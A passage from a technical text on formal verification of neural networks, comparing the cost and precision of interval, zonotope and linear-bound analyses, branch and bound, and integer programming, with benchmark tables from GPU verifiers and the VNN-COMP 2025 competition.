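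## What the analyses cost and how large a network they can handle

Gradient descent on the lower slopes repeats the whole back-substitution at every step, so the computation needed for a single pass limits which networks these methods can handle. We can estimate this by counting the multiplications for a fully connected network with n0 inputs and L layers of n neurons each. Affine layers account for nearly all of them, because the ReLU rules need far less work per neuron.

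### Counting multiplications

An affine layer with n inputs and n outputs has n² weights. Interval analysis multiplies each weight by one concrete bound to get the lower end of the sum and by another to get the upper end. The whole analysis therefore takes about as much computation as running the network on two inputs, and it grows as n²L over L layers.

A zonotope starts with n0 noise symbols, and each layer of ReLUs can add n more, so there are up to n0 + nℓ symbols after layer ℓ. The generator matrix has one column per symbol, and an affine layer multiplies every column by all n² weights. Layer ℓ therefore costs about n²(n0 + nℓ). Summed over all layers, this gives roughly

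n²·n0·L + n³L²/2.

DeepPoly needs bounds l and u for every neuron that feeds a ReLU. At layer ℓ it starts with n expressions, whose coefficients form an n×n matrix, and each round of back-substitution multiplies this matrix by the weights of one earlier layer. Each matrix product takes n³ multiplications, and layer ℓ needs about ℓ products. Over L layers, the total grows as n³L²/2, plus a similar term in n0 for the last step to the inputs. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) gives the same order, quadratic in the number of layers and cubic in their width.

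For an MNIST network with 784 inputs and six layers of 500 neurons, the interval formula gives 1.5 million multiplications. The zonotope formula gives 3.4 billion, about 2,300 times as many, with 1.2 billion for the input symbols and 2.25 billion for the ReLU symbols. Doubling the width raises the zonotope total to 23 billion, and doubling the depth instead raises it to 11 billion.

Zonotopes and back-substitution take about the same amount of computation because they compute the same kind of matrix product in opposite orders. If both use DeepZ's slopes, an error that enters at the ReLUs after layer 2 affects layer 5 through the product W5·D4·W4·D3·W3, where Wi is the weight matrix of layer i and Di is the diagonal matrix of ReLU slopes after layer i. The zonotope analysis already has D4·W4·D3·W3 in its generator matrix and multiplies it by W5 from the left. Back-substitution starts with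 W5 and multiplies by the other matrices from the right. There are about L²/2 pairs of layers, and each pair requires one n×n matrix product.

A zonotope analysis carries every symbol forward through each layer, while DeepPoly traces each queried neuron back to the inputs. DeepPoly does this once for the lower bound and once for the upper, because the two bounds use lines with different slopes. DeepZ uses parallel lines, so one set of coefficients serves both bounds.

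### What breaks the tie

A stable ReLU adds no noise symbol. If only a tenth of the ReLUs in the six-layer example are unstable, the ReLU symbols account for about 0.2 billion multiplications instead of 2.25 billion. Stable ReLUs don't reduce the work in the original DeepPoly, because it runs a full back-substitution for every neuron that feeds a ReLU, even if that ReLU turns out to be stable.

Convolutional layers are sparse. Each neuron depends on only a small window of the previous layer, so most entries of the weight matrix are 0. A zonotope analysis can treat each column of the generator matrix as an image and apply the ordinary convolution to it. The first DeepPoly implementation stored every coefficient with the index of its neuron. This format skips the zeros, but it doesn't exploit their regular pattern and is poorly suited to parallel hardware.

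DeepPoly can run in less memory than a zonotope analysis. A zonotope analysis has to keep the generator matrix, because the next layer multiplies it again. With 30,000 neurons and 30,000 symbols, a full matrix takes 7.2 gigabytes in 64-bit arithmetic. Between queries, DeepPoly stores only the weights and two lines per ReLU. The matrix for a back-substitution can be just as large, but its rows are independent, so a verifier can process a few rows at a time or spread them over many processors.

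These differences explain much of why DeepPoly was faster than DeepZ on fully connected networks and slower on convolutional ones in the 2019 tests. The fully connected networks had many unstable ReLUs, and DeepPoly left fewer ReLUs unstable than DeepZ did. Its lower slopes of 0 also remove neurons from an expression. The largest convolutional networks were trained with DiffAI, which leaves few ReLUs unstable, so DeepZ's zonotopes stayed small while DeepPoly still substituted for every neuron. The tests did not separate the effect of the training from the effect of the sparse weights.

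The implementation matters too. Neuton, a compiler for certifiers that Singh and colleagues present in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, runs both domains in one framework that exploits sparsity. Its times for a batch of ten images, in seconds, do not repeat the 2019 pattern:

| Network | Training | Intervals | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
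| MNIST, 6 × 500, fully connected | against attacks | 0.11 | 1.37 | 4.19 |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024, fully connected | standard | 0.07 | 0.69 | 1.55 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 × 500, fully connected | standard | 0.11 | 4.10 | 7.91 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | DiffAI | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvMed | against attacks | 0.06 | 2.74 | 2.96 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.12 | 52.9 | 52.1 |

DeepZ is two to three times faster on the fully connected networks, close to the factor of two expected from the operation count. The radii in these tests are small, only 0.00004 for the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, which should leave few ReLUs unstable, and that helps DeepZ. On the largest convolutional network, the two analyses take equally long. Neither set of measurements supports a general ranking by speed.

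### GPUPoly

GPUPoly, a verifier built by Müller and colleagues, runs DeepPoly on a graphics processor. They report that verifiers built on standard GPU libraries, which multiply full matrices, run out of memory at about 170,000 neurons. GPUPoly avoids this by storing only the coefficients that can be nonzero.

For each neuron and each earlier layer, it computes the *dependence set*, the neurons in that layer that can influence the neuron. In a convolutional layer this set is a block that covers a square window and all channels. One step further back, a window of width w grows to

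(w − 1)·s + f,

where f is the width of the filter and s is the stride, the distance between neighbouring filter positions. With 3×3 filters and stride 1, the width grows from 1 to 3, 5, 7 and so on. In a layer of 32×32 positions and 32 channels, the first window holds 288 of 32,768 neurons, less than 1%. Five layers back, the window is 11 wide and holds about 12%. GPUPoly packs each block into a small dense matrix, which a graphics processor multiplies efficiently.

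Residual networks contain skip connections, which carry a layer's output past several layers and add it back later. GPUPoly substitutes through the two branches separately and adds the coefficients where the branches meet. If the matrix for a whole layer does not fit in memory, GPUPoly processes the rows in chunks.

GPUPoly also saves work by stopping early. Tighter concrete bounds do not help once a ReLU is known to be stable, so GPUPoly runs a quick interval analysis first and substitutes only for neurons that this analysis has not proved stable. During the substitution it recomputes their bounds regularly and drops each neuron as soon as the bounds show that it is stable. In the example network, intervals place x7 in [0, 4]. DeepPoly would substitute back to the inputs to lower the upper bound from 4 to 3, but the lower bound of 0 already shows that the ReLU is stable, so GPUPoly can skip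 this work and still set x9 = x7.

The table gives GPUPoly's median time per image on one Nvidia V100. The MNIST tests used all 10,000 test images, and the CIFAR-10 tests used the first 1,000. "Proved" is the share of correctly classified images for which the proof succeeded.

| Network | Neurons | Training | ε | Proved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6 × 500 | 3,010 | standard | 8/255 | 7,291 of 9,844 | 9 ms |
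| MNIST ConvSuper | 88,000 | standard | 8/255 | 8,885 of 9,901 | 266 ms |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18 | 558,000 | against attacks | 1/500 | 648 of 823 | 397 s |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 268 of 372 | 17 ms |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 229 of 356 | 34.5 ms |

The two ResNet18 networks have the same number of neurons, but one took more than 20,000 times as long to analyze as the other, even though its radius was much smaller. Early termination succeeds for most neurons of the DiffAI network. Serre, Müller and colleagues report in a poster, also titled *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, that GPUPoly has the same runtime as DeepPoly on networks trained against attacks. Even on DiffAI networks, early termination fails for some images and the analysis takes orders of magnitude longer, which the median runtime does not reflect.

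The figure of 34.5 milliseconds for nearly a million neurons therefore applies to a network that is unusually easy to certify. That network also classifies only 356 of the 1,000 images correctly, compared with 823 for the ResNet18 trained against attacks.

GPUPoly proved the same properties as the original CPU version of DeepPoly on six networks that both could handle. By median time, GPUPoly was about 900 to 68,000 times faster, though the paper's text gives a speedup of at most 250 for normally trained networks. The speedup comes partly from the hardware and partly from the algorithm.

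CROWN-IBP is faster because it skips back-substitution for hidden neurons. It takes their l and u from intervals and substitutes back only from the margins. With nine margins, each step multiplies a matrix of nine rows instead of n, so the number of operations returns to the order of n²L. But this loses most of the precision. On the three normally trained networks, CROWN-IBP proved no properties, while GPUPoly proved 20,695.

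### Shorter substitutions and block summaries

A verifier can also stop each back-substitution after p layers. Every layer then needs at most p matrix products, so the number of operations falls from n³L²/2 to about p·n³·L, which is linear in depth. Singh and colleagues varied p from 0 to the full depth of each network. Precision generally kept improving as p increased on networks with standard training, but soon levelled off on networks trained against attacks.

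They also used Neuton to try designs that no existing library offered, and averaged their precision over 32 networks. DeepPoly scored 74% and intervals 23%. A hybrid that uses DeepZ for the early layers, intervals for the middle and DeepPoly at the end scored 51% and was faster than DeepPoly on every network. A design that reuses expressions from earlier substitutions scored 53% and was faster than DeepPoly on 24 of the 32. Running the zonotope and DeepPoly analyses side by side, and keeping the tighter concrete bound for each neuron, gave exactly the same precision as DeepPoly and took longer on all 32.

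*Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhong, Ta and colleagues, 2021) describes BBPoly, a verifier that divides the network into blocks of, for example, three affine layers. When the analysis reaches the end of a block, it stores a summary that bounds each neuron there by linear expressions in the neurons at the block's start. Later substitutions cross the whole block in one step, and the verifier can delete the bounds inside it.

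The summary loses some cancellation. In the example network, suppose a block runs from the inputs to x7 and x8. With DeepPoly's slopes its summary contains

x7 ≤ x1 + 2 and x8 ≤ 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1.

The upper bound of x11 starts as x7 + 0.5x8 + 2. With the summary, this becomes 1.25x1 + 0.25x2 + 4.5, which is at most 6, whereas layer-by-layer substitution gave 5.5. The difference comes from x6, which has coefficient 1 in x7 and −0.5 in 0.5x8. Layer-by-layer substitution adds these coefficients to get 0.5 before replacing x6 with a bound. The summary has already replaced x6 with its upper bound in x7 and its lower bound in 0.5x8, so the coefficients can no longer be combined.

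Block summaries alone reduce the running time by a constant factor. To make it linear in depth, BBPoly either limits the number of steps or writes every summary directly in terms of the inputs, which can then be reached from the start of a block in one step. Zhong and colleagues report that the CPU version of DeepPoly took about 41 hours on one image with the DiffAI-trained ResNet18 at ε = 8/255. BBPoly with summaries over the inputs averaged 16 minutes per image on this network, and for one image it used 11.4 gigabytes of memory, compared with 20.6 for DeepPoly. On ResNet34 it averaged 22 minutes per image and proved 22 of 39 images robust. It was clearly less precise than DeepPoly on a narrow nine-layer MNIST network.

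### Merging noise symbols

For zonotopes, the growth with depth comes from the symbols. *Order reduction* limits it by merging symbols, which replaces the zonotope with a larger one that has fewer of them. The method takes as many linearly independent directions as there are neurons and writes each column of the old generator matrix as a weighted sum of these directions. For each direction, the sum of the absolute weights gives the length of its new column. The result is sound because the old symbols cannot move a point further along any new direction than the length of that direction's column.

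In the example network, the zonotope for x5 and x6 has four symbols:

- x5 = 0.5 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e2 + 0.5e3
- x6 = 0.5 + 0.5e1 − 0.5e2 + 0.5e4

Merging them along the two axes gives x5 = 0.5 + 1.5f1 and x6 = 0.5 + 1.5f2, where f1 and f2 are new symbols. This is a box of area 9 around the original octagon of area 7. The box loses the correlation between x5 and x6, so x7 now ranges over [-2, 4]. DeepZ's rule then gives a lower bound of −1/3 on the margin, and the proof fails.

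Merging along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead gives x5 = 0.5 + f1 + f2 and x6 = 0.5 + f1 − f2. The area is 8, but x7 = 1 + 2f1 still ranges over [-1, 3]. The lower bound on the margin is also still 0.25, so the choice of directions affects what the merged zonotope can prove.

Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, choose them by principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which the columns spread out most. In this symmetric example, the method could return either the axes or the diagonals.

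CH-Zonotope adds a box to the merged zonotope, which gives each neuron an additional error term of its own. New ReLU errors go into the box until the next affine layer turns them into ordinary error terms. With regular merging, the computation for L layers of width n grows as n³L, compared with n³L² for plain zonotopes and for linear bounds.

CH-Zonotope was designed for monDEQs, networks that apply the same layer repeatedly until the values stop changing. The number of repetitions has no fixed limit, so a zonotope that grows with every step is impractical. The analysis must also check whether the set after a step lies inside the set before it, because if it does, the set contains every final state. This check is co-NP-complete for general zonotopes, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. CH-Zonotope allows a sound test that takes about n³ operations but may miss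 some true inclusions.

Müller and colleagues tested 100 images on each of several monDEQs. On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with 800 repeated neurons and ε = 2/255, the analysis certified 29 images, taking 41 seconds for each. An attack had failed to fool the network on 32 images, so the analysis missed at most three robust ones. On an MNIST network with 87 repeated neurons, the full domain certified 30 images, while the box part alone certified none.

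### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence, such as sound, by applying the same cell at every time step, so its depth grows with the length of the sequence. The usual cell, the LSTM (long short-term memory), also multiplies uncertain quantities, as in sigmoid(x)·tanh(y), where x and y both depend on the input. The graph of this function is a curved surface over a rectangle, so a linear bound is a plane rather than a line, and no simple formula gives the best one.

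*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes how Prover, a verifier based on DeepPoly, finds such planes. Prover samples points from the rectangle and solves a linear program for the plane that lies below the function at all sampled points with the smallest total gap. The plane may still rise above the function between those points, so Prover computes the largest violation over the whole rectangle and lowers the plane by that amount to make it sound.

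As with the slopes for ReLU, the plane with the smallest gap may not give the best margin. Prover therefore computes several planes per operation and uses gradient descent to find a weighted average that raises the margin's lower bound. Any weighted average of valid lower planes is also valid. Ryou and colleagues describe Prover as the first verifier to certify realistic speech classifiers based on recurrent networks, including the squares and logarithms that turn a sound signal into the network's input.

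### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture of current language models, multiply uncertain quantities together in every layer. Their attention step computes a score for each pair of words by multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the network multiplies these weights by another set of vectors. If the input words can change, both factors in each of these products are uncertain.

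For linear bounds, suppose x and y have lower concrete bounds lx and ly. Since (x − lx)(y − ly) is never negative,

xy ≥ ly·x + lx·y − lx·ly.

The gap between the two sides is exactly (x − lx)(y − ly), which can be as large as the width of x's range times the width of y's. A zonotope covers the nonlinear part with a new symbol, as in Taylor1+, whose coefficient is at most the product of the two half-widths. In both cases, doubling all the widths quadruples the error, and a score that sums 64 products accumulates 64 of these errors.

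Softmax gives score si the weight exp(si) divided by the sum of exp(sj) over all j. Bounding the numerator and denominator separately ignores their correlation. If two scores are always equal and range over [-1, 1], both weights are exactly 0.5, but dividing the separate ranges gives [0.07, 3.7]. It helps to divide by the numerator first, which turns the weight into

1 / (the sum of exp(sj − si) over all j).

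The differences sj − si let shared noise symbols cancel before the exponential, and the example then gives exactly 0.5.

Bonaert and colleagues extended zonotopes to transformers in 2021 with a verifier called DeepT. A language model represents each word as a vector, and a common robustness property lets this vector move by a limited Euclidean distance, so its possible values form a ball. Ordinary noise symbols describe boxes, which fit a ball badly. DeepT's *multi-norm zonotope* therefore combines ordinary symbols, which vary independently between −1 and 1, with a second group that forms a vector of length at most 1.

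The range of a neuron is still easy to compute. Its half-width is the sum of the absolute coefficients of the ordinary symbols plus the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector of the symbols that are bounded jointly. For 3p1 + 4p2, where the vector (p1, p2) has length at most 1, the range is [-5, 5], whereas independent symbols would give [-7, 7]. With 128 equal coefficients, independent symbols would give a range more than 11 times as wide. Affine layers remain exact, and ordinary symbols represent the errors from ReLUs, products and softmax.

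### From certified networks to deployed models

The ResNet34 analysed with GPUPoly has 967,000 neurons, but it classifies images of only 32×32 pixels, and its training made it easy to certify. In 2025, Singh and colleagues compared certifiers on 32 smaller networks. The largest, the CIFAR-10 ConvBig, had about 62,000 neurons, and DeepPoly needed 21 gigabytes of memory to analyse ten images on it.

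Deployed language models are several orders of magnitude larger. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 96 layers, each with 49,152 hidden neurons in its feed-forward part. That makes 4.7 million neurons per token (a word or piece of a word) and nearly 10 billion for its full context of 2,048 tokens, about 10,000 times as many as in the ResNet34.

A full generator matrix for GPT-3 would also need far too much memory. GPT-3 represents each token by 12,288 numbers between layers, so the full context has about 25 million numbers. If each had its own noise symbol, the matrix at a single layer would take 2.5 million gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. A property that changes one word in a short prompt needs far fewer input symbols, but the nonlinear steps in each layer still add new ones. Merging symbols or processing rows in chunks can reduce the memory, but merging loosens the bounds and chunking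 takes more computing time.

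## The limit of relaxing neurons one at a time, and ways past it

Faster hardware would let DeepZ and DeepPoly handle larger networks but would not make their bounds exact. In the example network, DeepPoly gives x7 = x5 + x6 an upper bound of 3, although x7 never exceeds 2. Changing the lower slopes does not affect this bound because it depends only on the chords above x5 and x6. A linear program that uses all three edges of every triangle also gives 3. In 2019, Salman and colleagues argued that a class of verifiers shares this limit, which they called the convex relaxation barrier.

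### The barrier argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Each verifier in the class encloses the graph of each ReLU in a separate convex set, using only that ReLU's bounds l and u.
- The triangle relaxation is the smallest convex set that contains this graph, so every such enclosure contains the triangle.
- Therefore the linear program built from the triangles, or *triangle program* for short, allows the fewest points, and no verifier in the class can prove a higher lower bound on the margin.

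The class includes Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly. We can see the loss in the example network at the input (1, 0), where x3 and x4 are both 1, so the true outputs x5 and x6 are also 1. But the chord from (−2, 0) to (2, 2) passes through (1, 1.5), so each triangle allows an output of 1.5. No constraint limits x5 and x6 jointly, so the program allows x7 = 3.

A verifier with optimised slopes can beat a triangle program that uses looser values of l and u. Salman and colleagues therefore use triangle programs to compute l and u for every neuron too, layer by layer, so no method in the class can get better values at any layer.

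Some verifiers solve a dual problem instead. They multiply any violation of each equation y = ReLU(x) by a chosen multiplier, and minimise the margin plus these terms. Every choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound. The barrier still applies, even though these verifiers use the exact equation instead of the triangle. Once the multipliers are fixed, the minimisation separates into one small problem per neuron, which is to find the lowest value of a linear function on the graph of a single ReLU. A linear function has the same minimum on a set as on the smallest convex set containing it, which here is the triangle. Salman and colleagues prove that the best multipliers give exactly the triangle program's bound, and that the same holds for the corresponding relaxations of sigmoid, tanh and several other activations.

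### How much the triangle program gains in practice

The barrier would matter little if the triangle program were nearly exact, so Salman and colleagues tested this by solving the program in full for many networks. This took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. They compared the results with those of a greedy method by Wong and Kolter, which computes bounds by a backward pass like CROWN's.

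One experiment measured the *robust error*, the share of MNIST test images that the network misclassifies, either unchanged or after some change within ε. Attacks give a lower bound on the robust error by finding images that the network gets wrong, and verifiers give an upper bound by proving that other images are robust. Mixed-integer programming, which can settle each image exactly given enough time, gives both bounds. The table covers networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

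| Training | ε | Range from integer programming | Upper bound, triangle program | Upper bound, greedy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| against attacks | 0.03 | 4.2% to 5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| against attacks | 0.1 | 16.3% to 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| standard | 0.02 | 10.2% to 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| with Wong and Kolter's bounds | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the first row, the greedy method's upper bound is at least 7.6 percentage points too high, and the triangle program lowers it by only 3.4 points. The gap is small in the last row because training had adapted that network to such bounds. The second row is harder to interpret because integer programming hit its one-hour limit and left a wide range.

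Another experiment measured the largest radius each method could certify on ten images from each dataset. For MNIST networks with standard training or training against attacks, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the factor was 1.5 to 2. These factors may overstate how loose the bounds are, because the attack may have missed harmful changes at smaller radii. The comparison with integer programming avoids this problem and shows that even the best method in the class leaves many robust images unproved.

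### Using all of a neuron's inputs

The triangle is the smallest convex set only if we treat ReLU as a function of a single number. In a network, that number is a weighted sum of earlier neurons, and the triangle bounds ReLU's output using only the sum, not the individual values that produced it.

Take y = ReLU(a + b) with a and b each in [-1, 1]. The sum lies in [-2, 2], so the chord gives y ≤ 0.5(a + b) + 1. At a = 1 and b = −1, this allows y = 1, although the true value is 0. Two tighter bounds are

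y ≤ 1 + a and y ≤ 1 + b.

The first bound holds because b is at most 1 and 1 + a is never negative. The second holds for the same reason, with a and b swapped. The chord is the average of these two bounds.

This already gives the exact bound in the example network. Since x5 = ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2 and x6 = ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, their sum is at most 2. The calculation gets past the barrier even though it relaxes x5 and x6 separately.

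Tjandraatmadja and colleagues describe all such inequalities for a ReLU whose inputs fill a box. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many of them, but a short routine finds the one that a given point violates most, so a verifier can add inequalities only as needed. In tests on networks from the ERAN collection, their fast propagation algorithm surpassed the strongest algorithm possible under the barrier. The inequalities describe the smallest convex set only if the inputs fill a box. In later layers the inputs depend on one another, so some looseness remains.

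### Relaxing several neurons together

A verifier can also enclose several ReLUs in one convex set, but this helps only if it has information about how their inputs are related. If all we know is that x3 and x4 each lie in [-2, 2], they might both be 2, and then x5 + x6 really would be 4. Salman and colleagues prove that, over a box of inputs, the separate triangles already give the smallest convex set for a whole layer of ReLUs.

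In the example, the extra knowledge is that x3 + x4 = 2x1 and x3 − x4 = 2x2, so both lie in [-2, 2]. The pairs (x3, x4) therefore fill the diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The smallest convex set that contains every possible combination (x3, x4, x5, x6) has five corners, one for each corner of the diamond and one for its centre:

- (2, 0, 2, 0)
- (0, 2, 0, 2)
- (−2, 0, 0, 0)
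- (0, −2, 0, 0)
- (0, 0, 0, 0)

Five inequalities describe this set. Four are the familiar lower edges x5 ≥ 0, x5 ≥ x3, x6 ≥ 0 and x6 ≥ x4. The fifth replaces both chords:

x5 + x6 ≤ 0.5x3 + 0.5x4 + 1.

Since x3 + x4 = 2x1, the right-hand side equals x1 + 1, so x7 is at most 2. The margin x7 + 1 then lies in [1, 3], which is its exact range.

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues built this idea into the verifier kPoly in 2019. For a group of k ReLUs, kPoly uses DeepPoly to bound the sums and differences of their inputs, which gives a shape like the diamond. It cuts this shape into up to 2^k pieces according to the signs of the inputs. On each piece every ReLU is linear, so kPoly can compute the outputs exactly. It then takes the smallest convex set containing all the pieces and adds the inequalities that define it to the triangle program.

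The computation grows quickly with k. A group of three needs 26 bounds on its inputs and up to eight pieces, and a layer with 1,000 unstable ReLUs contains about 166 million groups of three. PRIMA (2022) approximates the convex sets, which reduces the computation enough to cover many overlapping groups. It also handles other activation functions, such as sigmoid and tanh.

Semidefinite programming accounts for interactions between neurons differently. It encodes the ReLU as y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0, then relaxes the products of neurons instead of the neurons themselves. Salman and colleagues note that neither this relaxation nor the triangle program is always tighter. For example, the triangle program can be tighter when each layer has one neuron. They also saw no clear way to extend the semidefinite method to activations such as max-pooling.

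No convex relaxation can be both exact for every network and fast. The tightest convex relaxation of a whole network would give the exact lowest margin, so computing it is no easier than solving the original problem, as Tjandraatmadja and colleagues point out.

### Integer programming

An exact alternative keeps the two modes of each ReLU separate. Mixed-integer programming gives each unstable ReLU y = ReLU(x) an extra variable z that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

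y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ uz and y ≤ x − l(1 − z).

If z = 0, these constraints force y = 0 and x ≤ 0. If z = 1, they force y = x and x ≥ 0. If z can take any value between 0 and 1, they describe the triangle again. The point where the triangle program finds x7 = 3 requires both z variables to be 0.75. The integer program only allows 0 or 1, so it excludes that point and returns the exact maximum, 2.

The solver has to search over the values of z, which can take a very long time. In Salman and colleagues' experiment, the network with standard training has only 200 hidden neurons, but with the one-hour limit the solver could only place its robust error at ε = 0.03 between 20% and 49%.

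RefineZono limits this work by using integer programming only in early layers, where few ReLUs come before a neuron. In later layers, it uses linear programming or DeepZ alone. Integer programming lowers the upper bound of x7 from 3 to 2, while linear programming leaves it at 3.

### Branch and bound

*Branch and bound* also separates the modes of ReLUs, but it splits only those that prevent a proof. The verifier first runs a fast analysis such as CROWN. If the result is inconclusive, it picks an unstable ReLU and makes two copies of the problem, one where the ReLU's input is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0, so that the ReLU is linear in each. The verifier bounds both copies, discards those that satisfy the property, and splits the others again.

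Suppose we want to prove that x7 is at most 2.5. The first analysis gives 3, which is not enough, so we split on the sign of x3:

- If x3 ≤ 0, then x5 = 0, and x7 = x6 is at most 0.5x4 + 1, which is at most 2. This case is finished.
- If x3 ≥ 0, then x5 = x3, and x7 is at most x3 + 0.5x4 + 1 = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1. This is still 3 at the input (1, 1), so the case stays open.

Splitting on x3 alone therefore does not improve the overall bound. We split the case that is still unproved on the sign of x4. If x4 ≥ 0, x7 equals x3 + x4 = 2x1, and if x4 ≤ 0, it equals x3. Both values are at most 2, so the proof needs only three cases instead of all four combinations of signs.

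A verifier can split the input region instead. Splitting the range of x2 into [-1, 0] and [0, 1] and recomputing the chords lowers the bound on x7 to 8/3 in each half. More splits would bring the bound closer to 2, but input splitting works well only for networks with a few inputs.

Fixing the mode of a ReLU also restricts the inputs, and if the verifier does not enforce this restriction, its bounds can be worse than before the split. In the case where x3 and x4 are both at least 0, x7 equals 2x1. Over the whole square, 2x1 can be as low as −2, whereas DeepPoly's lower bound without any split was 0. Inputs with negative x1 do not belong to this case, but back-substitution over the square still includes them.

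β-CROWN brings the restrictions back in without calling a linear programming solver. For any numbers β3 and β4 that are at least 0,

x7 ≥ x3 + x4 − β3x3 − β4x4

holds throughout the case, because x3 and x4 are not negative there. With β3 = β4 = 1, the right-hand side is 0, which is the exact lower bound. The extra terms only change the coefficients in back-substitution, so each round takes about as much work as in CROWN. The verifier tunes the β values by gradient descent alongside the lower slopes, and it can process many cases at once on a graphics processor.

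Once every ReLU in a case has a fixed mode, the best β values give the exact minimum. Branch and bound is therefore complete in principle, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

Joint relaxations and branch and bound can also work together. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that grew out of this line of work, can add *cutting planes*, which are inequalities that hold for every real run of the network but exclude some points of the relaxation. For example, the joint inequality x5 + x6 ≤ 0.5x3 + 0.5x4 + 1, added with a multiplier like β, would lower the bound on x7 to 2 without a split.

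### The verification competition

VNN-COMP compares such verifiers every year on hardware of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report results for seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each of the 16 regular benchmarks got 100. They scheduled the next edition for July 2026 in Lisbon.

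| Tool | Main technique | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| NeuralSAT | logical search over ReLU modes | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes with branch and bound | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
| CORA | zonotopes with splitting | 987.2 | 926 | 946 |
| NNV | star sets | 796.4 | 747 | 354 |
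| nnenum | star sets, zonotopes and linear bounds | 740.3 | 810 | 786 |
| SobolBox | sampling | 593.3 | 1,122, not sound | 317 |

Both domains are still in use. α,β-CROWN computes the same kind of linear bounds as DeepPoly, PyRAT and CORA are based on zonotopes, and nnenum uses zonotopes and has preliminary support for DeepPoly-style bounds. NeuralSAT borrows clause learning from logic solvers. When it rules out a combination of ReLU modes, it records which modes were responsible and skips every later case that contains them. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling, so its reports that a property holds are informed guesses, not proofs.

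Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound on GPUs. When they rescored the results with a small tolerance for rounding in counterexamples, α,β-CROWN reached 1,600 points, which means it had the best result on every regular benchmark.

α,β-CROWN completed 39% more proofs than PyRAT but found only 6% more counterexamples. Tighter bounds could explain this difference, but α,β-CROWN ran on a machine with a graphics processor and PyRAT on one without, so the results don't isolate the effect of the abstract domain.

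The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks and removed every image that plain CROWN could verify, so success on them depends on what a tool adds to the basic method. The networks are still modest in size. For example, the vision transformers in the separate extended track had two or three layers and classified about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

Another benchmark in that track, Relusplitter, makes verification harder by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable ReLUs. A simple case shows why this is harder. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so subtracting x gives 0. But for x in [-1, 1], the triangle program only bounds the result within [-0.5, 0.5], because it relaxes the two ReLUs separately. The strength of a relaxation therefore depends on the network as well as the function it computes.

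### Zonotopes with constraints, binary symbols and products

Several extensions of zonotopes make the noise symbols more expressive and allow asymmetric shapes. CH-Zonotope instead reduces the number of symbols.

A *constrained zonotope* adds linear constraints on the noise symbols. It can represent the triangle of possible pairs (x5, x6) in the example network with just two symbols and one inequality:

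x5 = 1 + e1 and x6 = 1 + e2, with e1 + e2 ≤ 0.

Without the constraint, this would be the square [0, 2] × [0, 2]. The constraint cuts off the half where x5 + x6 exceeds 2. Constrained zonotopes can represent every bounded convex shape with flat sides, and intersecting one with a linear inequality is exact. The star sets in NNV and nnenum work on the same principle.

With constraints, the symbols no longer vary independently, so summing absolute coefficients can give bounds that are too wide. Finding the exact range requires solving a linear program. Constraints alone don't remove the barrier either. If the analysis adds only the triangle constraints for each ReLU, it solves the same linear program as the triangle relaxation and again gets x7 ≤ 3.

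A *hybrid zonotope* adds binary symbols, which can be only −1 or 1. This is enough to represent a ReLU exactly. For x in [-2, 2], let b be a binary symbol and write

x = e1 + e2 and y = 1 + e1, with e1 ≤ b ≤ e2.

If b = −1, then e1 must be −1, so y = 0 and x ranges over [-2, 0]. If b = 1, then e2 must be 1, so y = x and both range over [0, 2]. Together, the two cases form the bent graph of the ReLU. If b could take any value between −1 and 1, the same formulas would describe the triangle relaxation. With many binary symbols, finding a neuron's range requires solving a mixed-integer program, which brings back the heavy computation of exact analysis.

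A *polynomial zonotope* allows products and powers of noise symbols. It can store (1 + e1)(2 + e2) as 2 + 2e1 + e2 + e1e2, whereas Taylor1+ had to replace e1e2 with a fresh symbol. It can also enclose a ReLU between two curves instead of two lines. For x in [-2, 2],

ReLU(x) = 0.5x + 0.25x² + 0.125 + 0.125e_new,

where some e_new in [-1, 1] makes the equation true for every x. The error term is a quarter of the size of DeepZ's, which was 0.5e_new.

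When we apply this formula to x5 and x6 in the example network and add them, we get

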